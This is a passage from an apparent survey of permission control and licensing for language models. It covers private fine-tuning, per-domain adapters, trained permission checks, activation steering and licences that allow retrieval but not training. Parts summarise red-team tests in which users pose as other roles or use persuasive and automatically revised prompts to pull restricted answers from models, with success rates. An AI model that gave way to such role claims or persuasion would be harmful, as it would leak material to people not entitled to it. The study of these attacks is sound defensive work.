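| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Guessing would score about 33% on the sentence pairs, so VaultGemma had learned nothing useful about the task. The researchers used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes in every condition to keep the comparison fair, but differentially private training usually needs large batches, so a company that tuned its settings might lose less accuracy.

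Losing facts is more of a problem, because companies often want the model to learn facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on AI topics too recent for its original training data. An automated checker judged 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so the private version had apparently learned no new facts about these topics. It still wrote full articles, but they contained many false statements.

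In a smaller experiment, GPT-2 was trained for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. With differential privacy at ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times per pass.

In *LLM-CEG* (2026), differential privacy seems to improve a model's predictions. Models fine-tuned on clinical text with differential privacy had a perplexity of about 120 to 122 on general sentences, compared with 180 for the ordinary fine-tuned model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The ordinary model had probably specialized too heavily in clinical language. But the test used only 50 sentences, none of them clinical, so it didn't measure what the models had learned from the training data. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private models often had lower perplexity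 than ordinary ones while making more factual errors.

Differential privacy therefore suits a company that wants its model to learn patterns many records share, such as a house style or a common document format. The company can then supply facts through retrieval, where an ACL can give HR access to a document and deny it to Bob. If the company instead fine-tunes the model so that HR can ask about the pay policy without retrieving it, the noise that hides the bonus figure from Bob will also hide it from HR.

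### Lower risk or access control

Bhatt and colleagues reject all of these defences as access control because they are "fundamentally probabilistic". An ACL determines with certainty whether Bob may open a file, and they want the same certainty about whether he may use a model trained on it. If only one answer in 10,000 leaks something, but 3,000 employees each ask ten questions a day, that is still three leaks a day, any one of which could reveal a planned merger.

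Others accept some leakage in exchange for a useful model. Ippolito and colleagues call defences against verbatim copying necessary but not sufficient, and Noor and colleagues hold that differential privacy greatly reduces measured risk but does not prove that extraction is impossible. According to Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, the US Copyright Office said in its May 2025 report on AI training that effective limits on a model's output can help a developer's fair use defence, because they reduce how much protected text reaches the public.

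How much leakage is tolerable depends partly on what the restriction protects. A filter that reliably blocks whole pages may be enough for a publisher, but not for Bob's employer, whose secret is two words long. The company can avoid the problem for its own files by separating weights by permission. It can't do that for text a vendor's model memorized in pretraining, where a filter or a refusal may be the only protection available.

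## Can permissions be built into the model itself?

With filters, refusals and added noise, Bob and the head of HR still use the same weights. An operator could instead use ordinary code to decide which weights each user gets, as with an ACL. Some researchers build models from separate parts so that the operator can leave out the parts a user has no right to. Others keep a single model and try to make it apply the permissions itself. A model that has learned to withhold the pay policy still contains it, whereas a part the operator leaves out can't contribute to the answer.

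### The all-documents rule

Bhatt and colleagues propose the strictest approach. Under their rule, a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its fine-tuning data. If U is the set of people who can use the model and d₁ to dₙ are the training documents, the rule requires

U ⊆ ACL(d₁) ∩ ACL(d₂) ∩ … ∩ ACL(dₙ)

Everyone in U is then already on every training document's ACL, so training doesn't expose those documents to anyone new, even if the model has memorized every word.

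The drawback is that a single restricted file can make the model off-limits to almost everyone. If Bob's employer trains a model on 9,999 files that all 3,000 employees may read, plus the pay policy, which only the 12 people in HR may read, then only those 12 may use the model. The company has to choose between including more documents and serving more people.

Bhatt and colleagues model the permissions as a graph, with documents on one side, people or groups on the other, and a line from each document to everyone on its ACL. A permissible combination of training documents and users is a biclique, meaning every chosen person has a line to every chosen document. If an administrator names the intended users, the software needs only one pass through the ACLs to find the documents that all of them may read.

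If the administrator has no particular users in mind, the software looks for the biclique with the most document-user pairs. Finding the largest one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Microsoft's shortcut starts from each distinct ACL. It collects every document that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It discards results with too few people or documents and keeps the one with the most pairs.

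Suppose D1 is open to Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dana, D2 to Alice, Bob and Charlie, D3 to Alice and Charlie, and D4 only to Alice. With the shortcut, there are four models to consider.

| Starting ACL | Training documents | Who may use the model | Document-user pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | D1 | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Dana | 4 |
| D2 | D1, D2 | Alice, Bob, Charlie | 6 |
| D3 | D1, D2, D3 | Alice, Charlie | 6 |
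| D4 | D1, D2, D3, D4 | Alice | 4 |

Training on D1 and D2 serves three people and training on D1 to D3 serves two, but both cover six user-document pairs, so they tie. An administrator could break the tie by requiring at least three users or at least three documents. Bhatt and colleagues suggest a future version that gives more weight to important people and files.

The shortcut can also miss the best answer. Suppose one file is open to Alice, Bob and Charlie, and another to Alice, Bob and Dana. Starting from either ACL gives one document and three people, or three document-person pairs. Training on both files for Alice and Bob would cover four pairs, but the shortcut does not test that option because no ACL lists just those two people. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this should be uncommon in companies, where a few groups typically control access to many documents.

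Microsoft offers an early version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which lets large customers fine-tune models on their own files. By this count, Bob's employer would do much better to leave the pay policy out. Fine-tuning on the other 9,999 documents for 3,000 people makes about 30 million document-person pairs, compared with 120,000 if the policy is included. HR would need its own model to benefit from fine-tuning on the policy.

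The rule makes it easy to withdraw one person's access. When Bob leaves HR, an administrator removes him from the HR model's user list without changing the weights. Restricting a document is more disruptive. If the company restricts a policy document that was open to all staff when it trained the general model, 2,988 people must stop using that model until the company retrains it. Bhatt and colleagues leave ACL changes and errors to future work.

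### One adapter for each set of permissions

A company can give each group its own adapter on a shared model instead of training a full model for each one. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) organizes the adapters by security domain, a set of documents that all require the same credentials. For example, all files open only to HR would form one domain, and those open only to finance would form another.

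During training, documents from a domain change only that domain's adapter. When Bob asks a question, the surrounding system looks up his domains and switches on the matching adapters. Because he doesn't supply the domain labels himself, he can't get HR access by claiming in his question to be in HR. Jayaraman and colleagues count the access control as correct only if every answer uses only the shared weights and the adapters from the user's own domains. The HR adapter may be on the same server, but it isn't used to compute Bob's answer.

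This is simple when each person has one domain. For people with several, the researchers tried three methods:

- Activate switches on all the relevant adapters and averages their effects while the model answers.
- Merge combines the adapters' weights in advance, for each combination of domains that users hold.
- Union trains a new adapter on the pooled documents of each combination.

Averaging worked badly because the adapters interfered with each other, and performance collapsed beyond two domains. Merging also got worse with each added domain, but less so than averaging. Union gave the best results but required the most training.

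### Measuring the separation

To check that such a system works, Jayaraman and colleagues define a measure called access advantage. An auditor asks a question about some domains twice, first as a user u who may read them and then as a user v who has access only to other domains. A relevance score between 0 and 1 rates how much each answer reflects the restricted material. The system passes at level α if

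average of [score(answer to u) − score(answer to v)] ≥ α

One version, the utility gap index, uses answer quality as the score. If the model answers 80% of questions about HR files correctly for HR and 30% for sales, the gap is 0.5. The other, the domain distinguishability index, uses membership inference. The auditor switches on the HR adapter and checks whether the test can distinguish the HR training files from the sales ones. If the HR adapter had also been trained on the sales files, the test would separate them less reliably.

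A high membership inference score is a good sign here, because it shows that the active adapter learned from its own domain and not from the others, whereas it is usually a warning that training data is exposed. Differences in subject matter could distort the comparison, as they did in early tests of membership inference, but the index averages over both directions of each pair. If HR files are easier to predict than sales files even without training, the score rises in one direction and falls in the other, so the effect should largely cancel out.

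The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four public datasets with 3 to 10 domains each. WMDP has questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, GPQA has difficult science questions, SimpleQA has short factual questions, and RCV1 has news stories. The final NeurIPS version adds a fifth dataset, PubMedQA. When users had access to one domain, five membership tests distinguished the active domain from the others with an average AUC of 0.93 to 1.00 on the original four datasets. The accuracy gap reached about 0.5 on SimpleQA, and the researchers consider anything above 0.2 enough evidence that the access control works.

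The table gives the average gap in accuracy when users had two domains.

| Dataset | Model | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| WMDP | Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| GPQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| GPQA | Mistral-7B | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| SimpleQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral-7B | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
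| RCV1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| RCV1 | Mistral-7B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Only Union has a gap above 0.2 everywhere. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute Merge's low figures to interference, which gave authorized users worse answers, rather than to leakage between domains. The simplest membership test, which uses only the loss, supports this explanation. Its AUC was still 0.85 to 0.96 with merged adapters, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for Union. An auditor who sees a small gap should check the scores for authorized and unauthorized users separately, because a gap can also shrink when unauthorized users get better answers.

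A merged adapter can still leak if the system gives it to the wrong person. An adapter that combines HR and finance contains material from both, so under the all-documents rule, only people with access to both may use it.

The utility gap also fails to show which score is higher. If a bug swapped the HR and finance adapters, each department would get the other's answers, but the gap would be as large as before. The membership version would reveal the swap because its AUC would fall towards zero.

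### How many adapters a company needs

With n domains, there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for 10 domains and more than a million for 20. Bob's employer would need far fewer, because 3,000 employees can hold at most 3,000 different combinations and most people in a department probably share one. But sharing a file with one extra person creates a new ACL, and so a new domain. Jayaraman and colleagues say their methods don't support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps or scale well beyond a handful of domains.

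Deletion also requires more retraining with Union. The pay policy is in the training data of every adapter whose combination includes HR, so if the company withdraws the policy, it has to retrain all of those adapters, whereas with Activate it has to retrain only one.

*FlexOlmo* (2025), a model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a similar idea to combine data from different organizations. Each data owner takes a copy of a shared public model and trains an extra module, called an expert, on its own data without sharing that data. The developers join the experts into one model, and a small component called a router selects which experts process each token. If an owner opts out, the operator can remove its expert, and with it the owner's contribution to the weights in use, without retraining the rest. But each expert covers an owner's whole collection, so a publisher that wanted to withdraw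 one novel would have to retrain its expert or withdraw its other books too.

In *DOMBA*, Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) combine the predictions of two models trained on documents with different access levels, using an average that stays close to the lower probability. Suppose only one of the models trained on the pay policy. After the words "a retention bonus of up to", that model gives "12" a probability of 90%, and the other gives it 0.01%. An ordinary average would be about 45%, but the harmonic mean, one of the averages they suggest, is about 0.02%.

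The restricted weights still affect this calculation, but the other model's output can override theirs. The average gives no protection if both models trained on a copy of the policy. If everyone uses the combined model, HR can't get the figure from it either. DOMBA therefore suits a company that wants to learn general patterns from restricted files without giving anyone their contents.

### Loading a document as an adapter

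An adapter can also cover much less than a whole department's documents. In parametric RAG, each document has its own adapter, and the system loads the adapters of the retrieved documents instead of pasting their text into the prompt. Researchers developed this mainly to avoid the extra computation of long prompts, but it also works well with document permissions, because the system can check Bob's permissions during the search as usual and load only the adapters for files he may read.

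Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the basic method, P-RAG. A language model first rewrites the document in several ways and generates questions and answers about it. The software then trains a small adapter on this material. When a user asks a question, the system adds together the adapters of the k best documents:

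weights in use = base weights + adapter(d₁) + … + adapter(dₖ)

With one adapter per document, the system can combine the right adapters for each question, so the company doesn't have to train one for every combination of permissions. If the company withdraws the pay policy, it also only has to delete that document's adapter along with the file. Until then, it has to protect the adapter as carefully as the file, because the training was designed to put the document's contents into it.

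When Tang and colleagues checked only whether each answer contained the correct fact, P-RAG wasn't consistently better than ordinary retrieval. Earlier studies favored P-RAG, but they used a score that penalizes long answers. In one example, ordinary retrieval gave a correct but detailed answer and scored 0.33, while P-RAG gave the same fact in a few words and scored 1. P-RAG was also much weaker at combining facts from several documents. Using the adapters and the text together gave the best results, but then the permission check has to cover both.

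An adapter compresses a document and can lose fine detail, which is a serious weakness if HR wants the exact bonus percentage. Training and storing an adapter for every file is expensive, and changing the base model generally means training a new set.

More efficient versions may weaken the separation. DyP-RAG trains a small network to turn any document into an adapter on demand. If the company trains that network on restricted files, the network might memorize some of their content and would then help produce the adapters used for Bob's questions. PolyP-RAG encodes a whole collection into a small set of shared experts and chooses among them for each question. If one expert holds material from both the pay policy and the holiday policy, an ACL can no longer separate the two.

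### Teaching the model to check permissions

Separate adapters need separate training, and a single model that applied the permissions itself would be easier to run. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model to write out a permission check before each response. The operator puts the user's permission labels in the system prompt. The model states which permission the question requires and which permissions the user has, decides whether they match, and answers or refuses.

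The training data includes examples of users with the right permission, users with the wrong one and members of the public with none. Li and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On WMDP, the models correctly answered 59.6% to 69.0% of authorized users' questions, within about two percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, accuracy for authorized users was 3 to 10 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. For users without the right permission, accuracy fell to nearly zero and the models refused almost every question.

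They also tried to get the models to answer WMDP questions without permission, using fixed prompts, persuasive arguments written by GPT-4o and an automated method that revises its prompts after each failure. When users had the wrong permission, no more than 0.27% of attempts succeeded on any model. Qwen3-1.7B was less reliable with members of the public, failing to refuse 6.5% of their questions without an attack and 9.1% under the most effective one.

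All of these figures depend on whether an answer contains the word "Sorry". The researchers trained the models to begin every refusal with it and counted an attack as successful if it was missing. This method would count a harmless answer without the word as a successful attack, and an answer that apologized and then revealed the secret as a refusal. The near-zero accuracy on unauthorized questions is some evidence that the refusals were real, but that figure comes from the tests without attacks.

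The comparison with SudoLM, an earlier method that also relies on permission labels in the prompt, may be unfair because SudoLM may not have learned the task. Attacks on it often succeeded more than half the time when users had the wrong permission, and it usually failed even without an attack. Li and colleagues report that they searched for the best learning rate for each method, but the rate they chose for SudoLM was 0.000005. In their experiments, Chain-of-Authorization couldn't tell permitted users from others when trained at twice that rate. This isn't conclusive, since the two methods train differently.

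In another experiment, the researchers took questions that a user was allowed to ask and forced the model to write that the permissions didn't match. Refusals rose from 0% to 100%, so the written decision controls whether the model answers. The restricted knowledge remains in the weights whatever the decision is, because the same weights have to answer authorized users.

The model also has to classify each question by the permission it requires. That is fairly easy for a WMDP question, which belongs to one of three subjects. It is harder for a request like Bob's for help with an email to a job candidate. If the model labels that request as ordinary correspondence, it can do the rest of the check correctly and still leak the bonus figure. Later fine-tuning could also make the model less likely to check permissions, just as it can weaken other refusals.

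### Steering the model's activations

Two methods from overlapping teams of researchers change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a request, without changing its weights. Both build on the observation that the same question produces measurably different activations depending on the user permissions described in the prompt.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call their method AAAC. For each department, they average the activations from a set of sample questions to get an anchor, c. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the activations h are from the user's own anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software changes the activations to

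h + a × (c_user − h) − b × Σ (c_other − h)

The sum covers the departments whose material the user is not allowed to see. The *a* term pulls the activations towards the user's anchor, and the *b* term pushes them away from the others.

The researchers tested AAAC on 11,000 invented questions for five departments of a company. When users pretended to have another role, their attacks succeeded 8% to 10% of the time with AAAC, compared with 28% to 31% when the system prompt contained the permission rules and about 90% when it didn't. AAAC also made restricted terms rarer in ordinary answers, though they were uncommon even without any access control.

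It isn't clear how much the steering contributes. The score for restricted terms was 0.013 both at the chosen steering strength and with steering turned off, and it varied irregularly at the strengths tested in between. Perhaps the refusals provided most of the protection, or the test was too small to detect the effect of steering. Zhang and colleagues note that the method can perform poorly on questions that legitimately span several departments, and that it doesn't track what a user learns over a conversation.

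Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, learn the adjustment from examples instead of calculating it from averages. They found that 13 of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B's activations accounted for 80% of the variation between permissions. PERMIT therefore changes the activations only within a small set of directions:

new h = h + α × Rᵀ(z′ − z), where z = R × h

R projects the activations onto those directions, z′ is the version adjusted for the user's permission, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The better of two versions calculates z′ as W × z + b, with a separate W and b for each permission. Setting α too low let restricted details through, and setting it too high also suppressed details the user was allowed to see.

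The tests used records from a medical dataset, with four user roles and four permission levels for each. Each prompt contained a whole record, but the user was entitled to only some of its fields. Without access control, about 97% of answers revealed something restricted. With the rules in the system prompt, the rate was 9.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and 42.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. PERMIT reduced these rates to 0.0% and 2.5% and kept most of the permitted details.

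The table compares the attack results for the three methods. They used different data and definitions of failure, so it doesn't rank them.

| Method | Where the protected information was | What counted as a successful attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Authorization, user with the wrong permission | The weights | An answer without "Sorry" | 0–0.27% |
| Chain-of-Authorization, public user | The weights | An answer without "Sorry" | 0–9.1% |
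| AAAC | No real secrets | An answer outside the user's permissions | 8.4–10.1% |
| PERMIT on Llama-3.1-8B | The prompt | An answer that revealed a restricted detail | 1.0% |

Neither activation method was tested on memorized documents like Bob's pay policy. The AAAC tests used an invented company whose files the models had never trained on, so the models had no memorized secrets to reveal. PERMIT withheld text that the model had just read. For records with clearly separated fields, ordinary code could delete the restricted fields before the model saw them, which would be safer than steering. Steering is more useful for free text, where permitted and restricted details share a sentence.

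Both methods could in principle also discourage a model from reciting memorized text, but the text would still be in the weights. Someone with a copy of the model could run it without the steering. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend adding PERMIT to existing access controls rather than replacing them.

### What the base model already knows

Switching off an adapter does not remove what the shared base model learned in pretraining, which can be substantial. For comparison, Li and colleagues built their own version of Permissioned LLMs, in which members of the public used the base model without an adapter. On WMDP, Llama-3.1-8B answered 48.0% of questions correctly without an adapter and 65.2% with the correct one, while guessing would give about 25%. On MMLU, it scored 62.0% without an adapter and 67.0% with the correct one, so withholding the adapter lowered the score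 by only five points.

The unauthorized users' correct answers drew on knowledge from pretraining, and the restricted adapter played no part in them. Li and colleagues treat this accuracy as a sign that Permissioned LLMs fail to block leakage. But the separation worked as Jayaraman and colleagues promise, since their guarantee doesn't cover what the model learned in pretraining. Unauthorized users would be much less accurate on a pay policy that had never left the company, because the base model could only guess at its contents.

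Chain-of-Authorization has an advantage here because it can train a model to refuse questions on a whole subject, wherever the model learned it. It could therefore supplement separate adapters. An operator could keep its own restricted files in adapters, where ordinary code controls access, and train the base model to refuse requests for particular material from pretraining. Those refusals would still be probabilistic, so the model might sometimes answer.

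The all-documents rule doesn't cover pretraining either, because it applies only to the files used in fine-tuning. When no fine-tuned model is open to everyone in a conversation, Bhatt and colleagues' system falls back on a general-purpose public model. That is safe for the pay policy if the policy was never public. But the public model may have memorized a novel that a publisher has licensed only to certain subscribers.

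## What happens to a licence that covers retrieval but not training?

A contract that licenses a publisher's archive to an AI company works much like an ACL, since it sets out who may receive the text and what they may do with it. Many recent contracts let an assistant retrieve articles but forbid the developer to train on them. A developer can follow that rule for the copies the publisher supplies, but the model may still reproduce articles it memorized from the web before the parties signed the contract.

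### What publishers sell

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that lets websites publish their terms in a form crawlers can read, has separate names for these permissions. In the RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025), "ai-train" means training or fine-tuning a model, "ai-index" means adding text to an AI system's search index, and "ai-input" means giving text to a model as input, which includes RAG. A publisher can allow some of these uses and prohibit others. Since fine-tuning counts as training, an operator with only a retrieval licence couldn't train an adapter on the articles, even if it could later delete the adapter.

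Publishers usually receive a lump sum or a fixed fee over several years for a training licence. Digiday's *WTF is AI 'grounding' licensing* gives the example of The New York Times, which made a $20 million deal with Amazon. The Copyright Clearance Center sells companies a licence to train AI systems on the works it represents and passes the fees on to rights holders.

Retrieval licences, often called grounding licences in the industry, more often charge for each use. On the marketplace TollBit, one standard licence lets an AI company use an article once in a summary, citation or grounded answer, and another lets it display the original once. Neither licence permits training, according to TollBit's *Licenses* page. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a similar marketplace, in which publishers set the terms for grounding, earn money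 according to the value their content delivers and receive usage reports.

In January 2025, the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) licensed its articles to the French developer Mistral for retrieval by the chatbot Le Chat, but not for training. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described the articles as "a module that connects to our system and can be disconnected" when the contract expires, according to the International Business Times.

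Some licences cover both retrieval and training. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses published text in the UK, offers one for companies that develop AI systems. Its *Generative AI Solution for Businesses* page lists training, fine-tuning and RAG among the permitted uses.

### A non-subscriber asks for an article

Suppose a newspaper licenses its archive to a public assistant for retrieval, on condition that only the newspaper's subscribers can get the articles. The operator keeps to the contract and never trains on the archive. But the base model had already been trained on a web crawl that included dozens of reposted copies of one famous investigation. Bob, who doesn't subscribe, asks the assistant for that article.

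The system looks up Bob's account, finds no subscription and leaves the archive out of the search. It retrieves two free pages on the same subject. The model then writes four paragraphs, two of which match the investigation almost word for word.

The retrieval log records Bob's account, his question, the refused permission and the two free pages. It has no entry for the investigation, because the system never fetched it. An auditor who read only the log would conclude that the paywall had worked. To find the leak, someone would have to save the answer and compare it with the archive. The operator has a licensed copy for this, but matching text would miss a paraphrase.

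A more detailed usage standard wouldn't help much. SPUR, a publishers' coalition, has drafted one that covers five events. Press Gazette's *SPUR publishes common language for tracking AI use of publisher content* lists them as retrieval, grounding (loading the text into the model's context), citing, display and engagement. Bob saw the newspaper's words, so a display arguably took place, but the software would report nothing because it has no retrieved document to attach the display to.

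Most articles are probably safer than this one, because models memorize little of most texts and much more of those that are widely copied. News agencies are unusually exposed. AFP's media clients publish its stories, so a single dispatch can appear on many websites. Mistral can disconnect the AFP module, but that wouldn't remove anything its models learned from those sites.

The risk also depends on an article's age. A model can't have memorized a story that appeared after its training data ended, which is one reason AI companies pay for live news. AFP's deal covers about 38 million articles going back to 1983, plus some 2,300 new ones a day. Later models could memorize the new stories if they train on copies of them.

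### The terms that memorization can defeat

If the operator pays per retrieval, the newspaper earns nothing from Bob's answer. RSL has a broader option, payment each time content "contributes to an AI-generated output", which could be read to include text recalled from the weights. But nobody can count those contributions, because the weights don't record which article influenced which answer. RSL's reporting rules cover only activity that the licence authorizes, so if the licence excludes training, they wouldn't require a report of Bob's answer. Payment per use also gives the operator a reason to let the model answer without searching, because those answers are free.

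Missing usage data can cost a publisher subscriptions as well as fees. University libraries look at usage when they decide which journals to keep, and a journal would look unused if students read its articles through a model's memory. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Making AI Use of Scholarly Content Traceable, Measurable, and Trustworthy* (2026) reports that poor visibility into AI use already makes subscriptions harder to justify. COUNTER, which sets the standards for usage statistics, has published preliminary guidance on AI.

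Attribution fails in the same way. Aaron Rubin, a licensing lawyer, told Digiday that a retrieval deal depends on whether the content appears in the output with a citation and a link, while a training deal doesn't assume that any particular text will reappear. In Bob's case, the text reappears without the link. The CLA also has a licence for workplace AI use, which lets employees put extracts from publications into prompts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025), employees who use the output externally must cite the published content they used as a prompt. An employee who got back a memorized passage without pasting in any published content would have nothing to cite under that rule.

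The lost link may be worth less than it used to be. *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026) reports that click-through rates from AI systems fell sixfold, and that by the end of 2025 publishers with licensing deals had lost almost all of their advantage over those without. But readers still need the attribution to check an answer.

A publisher that refuses a retrieval licence is in a similar position to the newspaper. About 5,000 of the 30,000 publishers on Factiva, a business information service owned by Dow Jones, have signed up for AI licensing, according to Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers*. Factiva can leave the other 25,000 out of what it supplies, but it cannot control what its customers' models learned from those publishers' websites.

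Corrections are especially important in law, where a later ruling can make a case worthless as authority. In June 2025, LexisNexis announced that users of the legal assistant Harvey could get answers grounded in its collection of US case law and statutes and checked against Shepard's Citations, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. The decisions are public, so a base model has probably trained on many of them. If it answers from memory, the user may get a correct summary of a case that a court has since overruled. Retrieval usually prevents this when it works, because models tend to follow a document in the prompt over what they memorized. Someone like Bob, whose search excludes the current version, doesn't get that protection.

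When a licence expires and the operator disconnects the archive, every user is in Bob's position. Even former subscribers' questions reach the model without the articles, and it may answer from memory. Under RSL, a company that relies on a website's terms has to check them again after 30 days unless the publisher sets another period. A retrieval system can drop an article as soon as the terms change, but removing it from the model's weights is much harder, and only retraining without it gives a firm guarantee.

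### Keeping licensed text out of the weights

One way to make retrieval permissions work is to train a model only on text that anyone may use and keep everything else in a database. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built such a system in *SILO Language Models*. They collected 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on parts of it. The model in their main experiments was trained on public-domain text and permissively licensed software sources, mostly code and legal documents. They put copyrighted books, news and private emails in a separate datastore that the model could retrieve from while generating text.

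They tried two ways of using the datastore. One was ordinary retrieval, which adds a block of text to the prompt. The other works one token at a time. For every token in the datastore, the software saves a numerical representation of the text that came before it. As the model writes, the software looks for stored contexts similar to the current one and checks which tokens followed them. It then mixes the two sets of probabilities:

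P(next token) = λ × P_model + (1 − λ) × P_store

λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The table shows perplexity, so lower is better. Pythia, the comparison model, is about the same size and trained mostly on text that wasn't permissively licensed.

| Text | SILO, no datastore | SILO, ordinary retrieval | SILO, token by token | Pythia, no datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
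| Enron emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books3 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight sources | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

The token-by-token method closed about 90% of the average gap between SILO and Pythia, while ordinary retrieval closed only 27%. The comparison somewhat favours SILO, because in each test it had a datastore of text from the same source as the test, and Pythia had no datastore. When Pythia was given one, it beat SILO. Both retrieval methods were considerably slower than the model alone, and a bigger datastore made them slower still.

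Min and colleagues tested removing text from SILO's datastore, using the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured how well SILO predicted each novel when the datastore held the other six, and again after removing those six. Average perplexity rose from 12.9 to 16.5, close to the 17.4 of the model without a datastore. Removal therefore worked as intended and required no retraining.

It worked because the model predicted the removed text poorly without the datastore. Suppose λ = 0.5 in the formula above, and the datastore gives the next word of a newspaper article a probability of 98%. If the model never saw the article, it might give that word 2%, for a combined 50%. When the newspaper withdraws the article, the probability drops to 2%. If the model had memorized a reposted copy and gave the word 96%, withdrawal would only lower the probability from 97% to 96%. An operator who attaches a removable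 datastore to an ordinary base model gets the second result for any text the model has memorized.

Even SILO's training text can contain long quotations from news articles, because it includes court opinions and Hacker News discussions. Min and colleagues warn that their licence labels are imperfect. They also note that an operator still needs permission to put copyrighted text in the datastore, and that the system can copy from that text.

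### Newer designs

In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep facts out of what the model learns. Their software marks factual phrases in the training text, such as dates and names. The model is trained to predict the surrounding words but not the marked phrases. Instead, it learns to signal when a fact is needed, and the software inserts the closest match from a store that links every entry to its source document.

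A version with 360 million parameters, trained on 90 billion tokens of web text, scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 1.3. Switching off the store lowered the first model's score to 0.5. On T-REx, a test of completing factual statements, switching off the store lowered the score only from 54.5 to 33.3, so the model had either learned some of the facts or could guess them from context. On the TOFU unlearning benchmark, deleting entries from the store was enough to make the model statistically indistinguishable from one that never had the deleted facts.

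For a publisher, this separation is weaker than SILO's. The model still trains on the prose around each fact, which RSL would count as training, and it could memorize that prose. But an operator can add new articles to the store without further training, so a retrieval licence could cover them. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders before pretraining, so the model can't connect facts to names. The rest of the wording would still be in the training text.

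*FlexOlmo*, which describes a model made of removable experts, reports an average relative improvement of 41% from combining the public expert with those of other data owners. The model suits publishers who will license training if they can later withdraw. SILO is the better fit for a licence that covers only retrieval, but Min and colleagues tested it only on a small model. An operator that buys access to a commercial model can't choose what that model trained on.

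### What a contract can require

A no-training clause is common and fairly easy to write. Mistral AI promises in its *Additional Terms* that it doesn't train on third-party content shown in its outputs. Under the CLA's workplace licence, a company that uses someone else's AI tool has to make sure that training on its prompts is switched off. A publisher can check compliance by auditing the developer's training records. It can also plant random strings in the files it supplies, or hold back a random half of its files and compare the two halves.

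These checks cover only the supplied copies. The publisher could ask for a broader promise that the model never trained on its articles from any source, but few developers could truthfully make it. Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026) notes that AI companies have already trained on large volumes of publishers' content, so many negotiations focus on future access.

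If the developer disclosed its training data, the publisher could at least learn whether its articles were used. The Brookings commentary cites a House of Lords committee's finding that limited disclosure makes it hard for rights holders to know whether developers have used their works. A list of crawled websites would only partly solve this, because it wouldn't show which of those sites had reposted the newspaper's investigation. A more useful clause would require the developer to search its training data for the archive's text and report how many copies of each article it found. The count would also show which articles the model is most likely to have memorized. The publisher would need an independent auditor to confirm the search, and an operator that rents its model from another company couldn't run the search itself.

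Extraction tests don't require access to the training data. A news publisher has good negative controls for them in the articles it published after the model's training ended. The contract would need to give the publisher access to the model with retrieval switched off, and require a new test whenever the operator changes the model. Failing to extract an article would not show that the model had never trained on it.

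Usage reports are hard to verify. Under SPUR's draft, a publisher can confirm from its own servers that an AI company fetched an article, but the company that owes the money reports the other four events. News Machines, a newsletter, points out that even a cryptographic signature would prove only who sent a report, not that it was true or complete. David Buttle, who leads the SPUR project, wants publishers to negotiate audit rights and have intermediaries do the checking. The CLA already reserves the right to audit customers of its workplace licence up to twice a year. An audit of the logs could expose an unreported retrieval, but Bob's answer didn't involve any retrieval.

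Research on protecting RAG systems has the same gap. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 73.3% of the studies on copyright or ownership mainly measured whether someone had used a collection, and none mainly measured how much protected wording reached the user.

### Rights holders and developers

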